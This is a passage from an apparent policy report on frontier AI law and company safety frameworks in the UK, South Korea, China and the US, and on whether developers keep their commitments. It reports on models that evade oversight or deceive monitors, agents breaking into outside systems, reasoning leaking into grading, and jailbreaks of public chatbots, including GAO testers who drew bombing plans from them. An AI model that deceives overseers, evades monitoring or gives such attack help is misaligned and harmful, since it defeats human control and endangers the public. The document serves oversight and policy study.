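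On 30 November Burnham gave a committee of MPs four principles for AI: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He suggested that the people checking developers might work inside the developers' laboratories. Burnham cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, not as a plan for a British law.

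Four days later, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed another voluntary agreement, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting held by King Charles. The signatories promised AI that is safe, honest and under human control, but LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

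The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then rejected a frontier AI law outright. He said on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and Reynolds feared they might withhold their best models from Britain. Officials also worried that a new regulator could cost the AI Security Institute its early access to American models. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

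The evidence on access is mixed. GovAI research cited by Smith found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The higher EU figure fits Reynolds's concern, but the difference is small, and Britain has no frontier law that could explain its own 7%. The major American companies also kept selling in the EU after its rules took effect, although Britain, as a smaller market, has less bargaining power.

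The institute's access to unreleased models is a more serious concern. If companies withdrew it, Britain would lose expertise it would need for a law. The committee sees this dependence on companies as a reason to legislate, because they can already withdraw access whenever they like. An international agreement would ease the dilemma, but Britain cannot secure one alone.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like EU law, it uses training compute to identify the most advanced AI, but its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. To qualify, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be able to seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The hypothetical model above, at 2.7 × 10^25 operations, would bring extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

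A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The law does not set capability thresholds or require developers to write their own, and it does not specify what test result should stop a release.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. For a large developer, the prospect of a government order or bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

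### China

China's binding rules cover AI services offered to the public. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. This allows the authorities to delay a launch, which the EU's rules do not routinely allow the AI Office to do. But China's rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so they do little about the dangers of internal use.

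The assessment sets numerical pass marks, but none for dangerous capabilities. Under technical requirements from 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions cover political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters. A model capable of helping someone make a weapon could pass, as long as it usually refused to do so.

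The Chinese government's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to the concerns of Western developers. Its second version, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes grading risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, but it does not specify a level of capability at which a developer must add particular safeguards or stop.

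## Rules in the United States

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois had. All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but none requires official approval of a model before its release. The states settled on this approach after two earlier attempts failed, one in Washington and one in California.

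### Two failed attempts

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after companies made their voluntary commitments to the White House. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. It provisionally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers did not have to achieve any particular test result or wait for the government to respond before releasing a model.

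President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not finished it.

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. For a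 first violation that caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to large, expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote in response, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed a new bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

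### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its requirements apply only to large developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

*SB 53* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a hacker closely directed the model would probably fall outside this definition.

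A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests whether models reach them and chooses safeguards. The framework must also cover the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), the developer must review the framework at least once a year.

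The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that this report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe any outside involvement. They can include all of this in a system card, so companies that already published detailed cards had little to add. Developers can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

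A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that broke into another company's servers and injured nobody might not meet any of these conditions.

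Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are not public, but they can cover prototypes that never leave the company, and EU law may not cover such prototypes.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and must update anyone who uses it on what happens next.

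The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. A $1 million fine equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. For the largest developers, the publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

### A company's own promises

SB 53 leaves each company to set a maximum level of risk, specify which tests a model must pass and define adequate safeguards. The company describes these decisions in its framework and must then follow them.

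Suppose a company promises in its framework to give outside experts two weeks with every new model before release. If it releases a model without doing so, the attorney general can seek a penalty. But the company can delete the promise first. It must then publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification. The public might not learn of the change until after the model's release.

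The law gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to break. A company can also put its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy like Anthropic's.

Before 2026, a company could drop a promise from its safety framework without explanation. SB 53 now requires it to give a public reason. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

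Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, notes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. It has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

### Lessons from the first year

The law's supporters see it as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the idea is to start with structured transparency and learn what further regulation should look like, without halting development of a valuable technology. Legislators could lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait too long.

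In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the approach a year after SB 53 became law, when some previously hypothetical risks had been documented. They consider the law a critical first step but think California must also strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

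The first two recommendations support some of the criticism from Americans for Responsible Innovation. A "trust but verify" approach requires someone who can check what companies submit, and so far California has been better equipped to receive their documents than to check them. Several basic questions also remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should prioritize incident reports.

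The public has little official evidence for judging the first year of California's law. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the state has until 1 January 2027 to begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of incidents and reviewing annually who counts as a frontier developer.

People have moved among the groups that designed the law, the regulators and the companies. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the 2025 expert report for Newsom and has joined Anthropic.

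### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original version, like SB 1047, prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers change it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that removed that prohibition. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely follows SB 53. California and New York both considered limiting the risk of a model but enacted disclosure laws instead.

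Some differences remain. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's financial regulator has broad power to write further rules. The regulator could therefore make the requirements more specific without a new law.

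Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, becoming the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
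| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

The audits will provide a routine outside check on compliance, which California lacks. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which leaves the content of the framework largely to the company, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. The penalties, up to $3 million per violation, are higher than California's, but Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that private citizens cannot sue under the act.

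Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models across the country. A company that operates in both California and New York can simply prepare to report every incident within 72 hours.

### Attempts to override state laws

The technology industry and many Republicans want a single federal rule to replace these laws. Congress can override state law, a power called preemption, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Republican leaders left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

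President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create federal rules for large frontier developers and block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws.

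*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan's office published in July, takes much of its definition of catastrophic risk from California law. State laws can therefore shape a federal law even if that law later replaces them.

Senate negotiators discussed a stronger version in September. Developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were meeting it. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the government could also block unsafe models, but that the bill would override state AI laws.

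*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that different rules in each state are costly and confusing. This argument is strong for AI regulation in general, where states have passed many unrelated laws, but weaker for frontier models, because the three state laws are already similar and apply mainly to companies that can afford to comply. The terms of a federal override matter more. The public might gain protection if Congress replaced these laws with a real limit on risk, but if it passed another disclosure rule and barred states from going further, they would lose the chance to try something stricter.

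### Executive Order 14409

According to Bullock, the Trump administration's position changed markedly after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Officials had spent months dismissing security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws. In early June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up government testing of frontier models.

The order directs national security agencies to develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary.

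Thirty days is longer than the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1 but shorter than the eight-week laboratory trial of biology novices. These tests concern only cyberattack, so a model could be very good at helping people make biological weapons, or at deceiving its developer, without crossing the threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The article proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. It also recommends that the government publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

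There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train its model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. Secrecy about the review process is harder to justify. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the White House described its review framework to a handful of companies but did not publish the details, and that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework.

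### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

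The agreement had no deadlines until the government's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

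The companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. Early audits may therefore have to rely on each company's own rules, as audits in Illinois largely will. The Accord will put auditors in place a year before Illinois requires them, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

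### Disclosure or compulsory testing

Many people outside the administration want Congress to go further. In September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. It also wanted models to be examined more before companies use them internally and before release. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

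Microsoft joined them on 8 December. Its president, Brad Smith, said that voluntary disclosure was not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the company calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Developers would still run their own tests and qualified outsiders would check them, with more scrutiny as the risk increased. Microsoft argues that governments are especially useful for testing frontier models because they have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack.

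Microsoft also wants the law to give officials powers before they need them. Officials could first demand more information or tests, then impose conditions on a release and, in the most serious cases, restrict access to computing power. Limits on autonomous AI research would tighten as systems became more capable and needed fewer people. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* that the plan would let officials halt frontier releases by mid-2027. Microsoft has less at stake than Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, whose models are the strongest and would be the first to need testing. But its proposal would give the government considerable power over a business Microsoft has invested heavily in.

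A congressional proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), starts from the way the United States regulates nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. It has three parts:

- Government agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents.
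- Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and review safeguards while the models were being built. They would have full access to facilities and models.
- AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm.

The hazard scale resembles Anthropic's safety levels, which also drew on biosafety rules, but government agencies would define the levels and the company could not rewrite them. The examiners resemble METR's staff at Anthropic, except that they would work for the government. The proposal does not specify whether they could stop a release, and it sets no test that every commercial model must pass.

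The argument against relying on disclosure is that a company can tell the truth about a dangerous model and still release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Disclosures can also leave out problems that government testers find. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a November report by the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog. Its investigators posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots, all already public, to plan a bombing and a strike on the power grid. The plans were workable, and each took less than 12 hours to obtain.

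Compulsory testing also has problems. A test can block a release only if someone decides what result is too dangerous, and developers have struggled to interpret their own results near a threshold. Officials who demanded certainty might delay useful models for months, but passing a quick test might reassure the public more than it should. False reassurance was one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047.

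The testers would also need to be independent of politicians. The American testing institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the institute's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that could influence the results might approve a favoured company's model or delay a critic's. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, though some tests would have to stay secret.

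A check just before release would also come too late for incidents like those of July 2026, when models broke into outside systems during development. Embedded examiners could have noticed the earlier warnings at OpenAI. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from the same month, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Officials could use this power before or after release, but only if they learned of the danger in time.

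## How good the frameworks are and whether companies keep them

A safety framework can fail because it requires too little of the company, because the company doesn't follow it, or because following it does little to reduce risk. Researchers have studied the frameworks' texts most closely because anyone can read them. Checking compliance usually takes information that only the company has, and measuring the effect on risk would require knowing what companies would have done without a framework.

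### What the texts promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks that METR had counted. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and divided them into four equally weighted areas. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if its treatment was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks and two others reviewed the scores.

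Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas, for an overall score of 34%, the highest of the twelve. OpenAI came next with 33%, then G42 with 24%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The last column of the table gives the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best provision any company had on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
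|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying what others have written. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from banks and power stations, which have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Even the best provisions on analysing risk score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods for it. Companies outside the leading five had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

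The frameworks were strongest on how a company decides whether to develop or release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. They were also fairly precise about protecting model weights, where companies can draw on ordinary cybersecurity practices.

The frameworks were weakest on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has thought of yet, where nine companies scored zero and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because most companies described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

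Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both made some commitments vaguer without clearly explaining why. Google DeepMind's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the third version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three review councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The scores for Anthropic were given before it rewrote its framework in 2026.

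### What a grade measures

One objection to grading documents is that it rewards good wording. Stelling and colleagues concede that they checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was. A company could set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still get credit for having a threshold. It could also raise its score by editing the document and changing nothing else. Meta beat Google DeepMind in their ranking, by 21% to 20%, because it had written more explicit promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release. Rankings based on a wider range of evidence put Google DeepMind well ahead. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third, though the researchers disclosed this.

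Wording still matters, because outsiders and the officials who enforce SB 53 can tell that a company has broken a commitment only if the commitment was clear. The scores are therefore a reasonable measure of how firmly a company has committed itself, but they are a poor guide to the safety of its models.

The Future of Life Institute used a broader method for its July 2026 index, in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Only four of the indicators concern safety frameworks. The experts also considered research, benchmark results, governance and companies' answers to a survey, so they could take account of conduct that a study of documents would miss. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. But the individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how the experts reached a result, whereas Stelling and colleagues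 published their reasons for all 780 scores.

The Future of Life Institute graded the companies' frameworks, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Anthropic also had the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its preparations against threats to human existence.

Despite their different methods, both assessments ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and found many of the same faults, including thresholds that nobody can measure, too little independent auditing and uncertainty about who makes the final decision. This agreement on the faults is more useful than the exact ranking.

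### The record on the White House commitments

The broadest study of compliance concerns the promises that companies made to the White House from 2023, which were simpler than the later frameworks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria (83%), while Apple, which signed a year later than most, met four (13%).

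Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming had covered every kind of risk on the White House's list. The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated material, is misleading because companies that made no audio or images automatically passed. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and some had good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. The low score for security may therefore reflect secrecy as well as neglect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done to meet each commitment, perhaps six months after making it. Anthropic (2026) now maintains a public account of how it meets its voluntary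 commitments, but this is the company's own description.

No comparable study covers compliance with the safety frameworks themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this partly to a lack of public information and of standardised outside audits. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases that a company disclosed or a watchdog noticed. A company that reports its own failures will therefore look worse than one that doesn't, so the number of known cases is a bad way to compare companies.

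### Cases at Anthropic, Google and xAI

In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy in the first year. It had run a round of tests late, left gaps in elicitation, left its safety buffer unproven, and replaced its sample tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update. Anthropic said that the new tests were better and that none of the four shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track compliance. It addressed three of the four shortfalls partly by changing the policy's text.

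Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on its models' abilities and safety. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, but that label did not reduce the risk, because people could already use the model.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material improvement in performance. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google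 later said it had also done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, but Google has not confirmed it.

xAI's case involves a number. In its August 2025 framework, the company set a limit of 50% on how often a model could lie on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports xAI's reply that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. This is a weak defence, since a coding agent that lies about its work can do real damage. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

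### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public allegation that a company had broken it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex and was treating the model's cyberattack capability as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a High cyber rating calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

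*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the text was unambiguous.

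OpenAI's better argument was that it had explained its interpretation when it released the model, but its case would have been much stronger if it had clarified the framework beforehand. The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. After the Hugging Face break-in that July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly put in place its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models used inside the company.

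### Eleven months without filters

The most serious known lapse involves the bioweapon filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 safeguards. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to Claude through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

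The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking anything and from recording what they would have blocked, so staff had no alerts to review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly. Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

Anthropic later had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to attack the model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's disclosure, notes that Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62. The company also argued that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts this,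 because an attacker stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

Anthropic reported all this itself in August 2026, in a risk report of the kind its policy requires, and revised its February risk assessment to be less favourable. It also worried that it might have similar gaps elsewhere. Mowshowitz shares that concern and is troubled by how long such mistakes last.

The August report disclosed another mistake that affects evidence about safety. When Anthropic trains a model by rewarding good results, it tries to keep the model's written reasoning out of the grading, so that the model does not learn to write whatever scores well. In 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview, the reasoning had leaked into the grading. Anthropic had thought it had removed almost every such leak. The mistake makes that model's written reasoning less trustworthy to reviewers who check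 it for signs of deception.

### Who checks the work

Compliance also depends on having staff to do the work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded the team and said that the leaders responsible for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

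In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks. The accounts differ on whether a single team still exists to assess the risks as a whole. OpenAI continued to assess its models after the change, and announced in early August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra.

Outsiders could settle more of these disputes if they had access to the companies' internal information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge their practices against relevant standards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers begin hosting assessors now. The assessors would first examine how developers monitor AI agents, what those agents are allowed to access, and whether models are aligned. Developers would publish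 their planned responses and name the people responsible for acting on the findings. Such an assessor might have noticed that the filters on the contractor platforms had produced no alerts for months.

Gallagher warns that audits achieve little if the company being audited writes the standard. She compares AI with accounting, where an independent board sets the rules that auditors apply and a federal regulator oversees the board. Others doubt that officials can write good technical rules for such a new field. Gallagher largely accepts this and prefers a model in which government sets the goals and licensed private bodies work out the methods.

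### Whether the frameworks reduce risk

The best evidence that frameworks change what companies do is that two companies accepted real burdens under rules they had written in advance. Anthropic built and ran its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI delayed work on Astra while its competitors carried on. But companies also take care when their frameworks do not require it, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. It also kept the next model, Mythos 5, from general release until stronger filters were ready, then released a version with those filters as Fable 5. Fear of lawsuits, pressure from customers and the convictions of staff could all produce such caution without a framework.

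Anthropic's decision to keep Model 2 in-house is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. The company told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it had never intended to release. Anthropic was also not slowing its development overall.

Tests of the safeguards themselves offer a more direct comparison. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI reliably jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not manage to do so with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

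All four developers have frameworks, so having one does not guarantee strong safeguards. The two models whose safeguards held came from the companies with the highest-scoring frameworks, which fits the idea that better frameworks lead to better protection. But with only four companies, this could easily be a coincidence. Companies that take safety seriously may also both write better frameworks and build stronger safeguards, without one causing the other.

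There is also evidence that companies weaken their frameworks when they become hard to keep. Anthropic's old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, although Gallagher notes that Holden Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Anthropic later dropped its AI R&D-4 threshold and its promise to pause. xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for cyber ability. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded them in July 2025, and the final version in August left them out.

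So far, companies have kept to their rules when this meant building filters or accepting a delay of weeks. No leading developer has given up its place in the market because of a framework. The frameworks probably led companies to introduce some safeguards earlier and make them more effective, but nobody has measured by how much.

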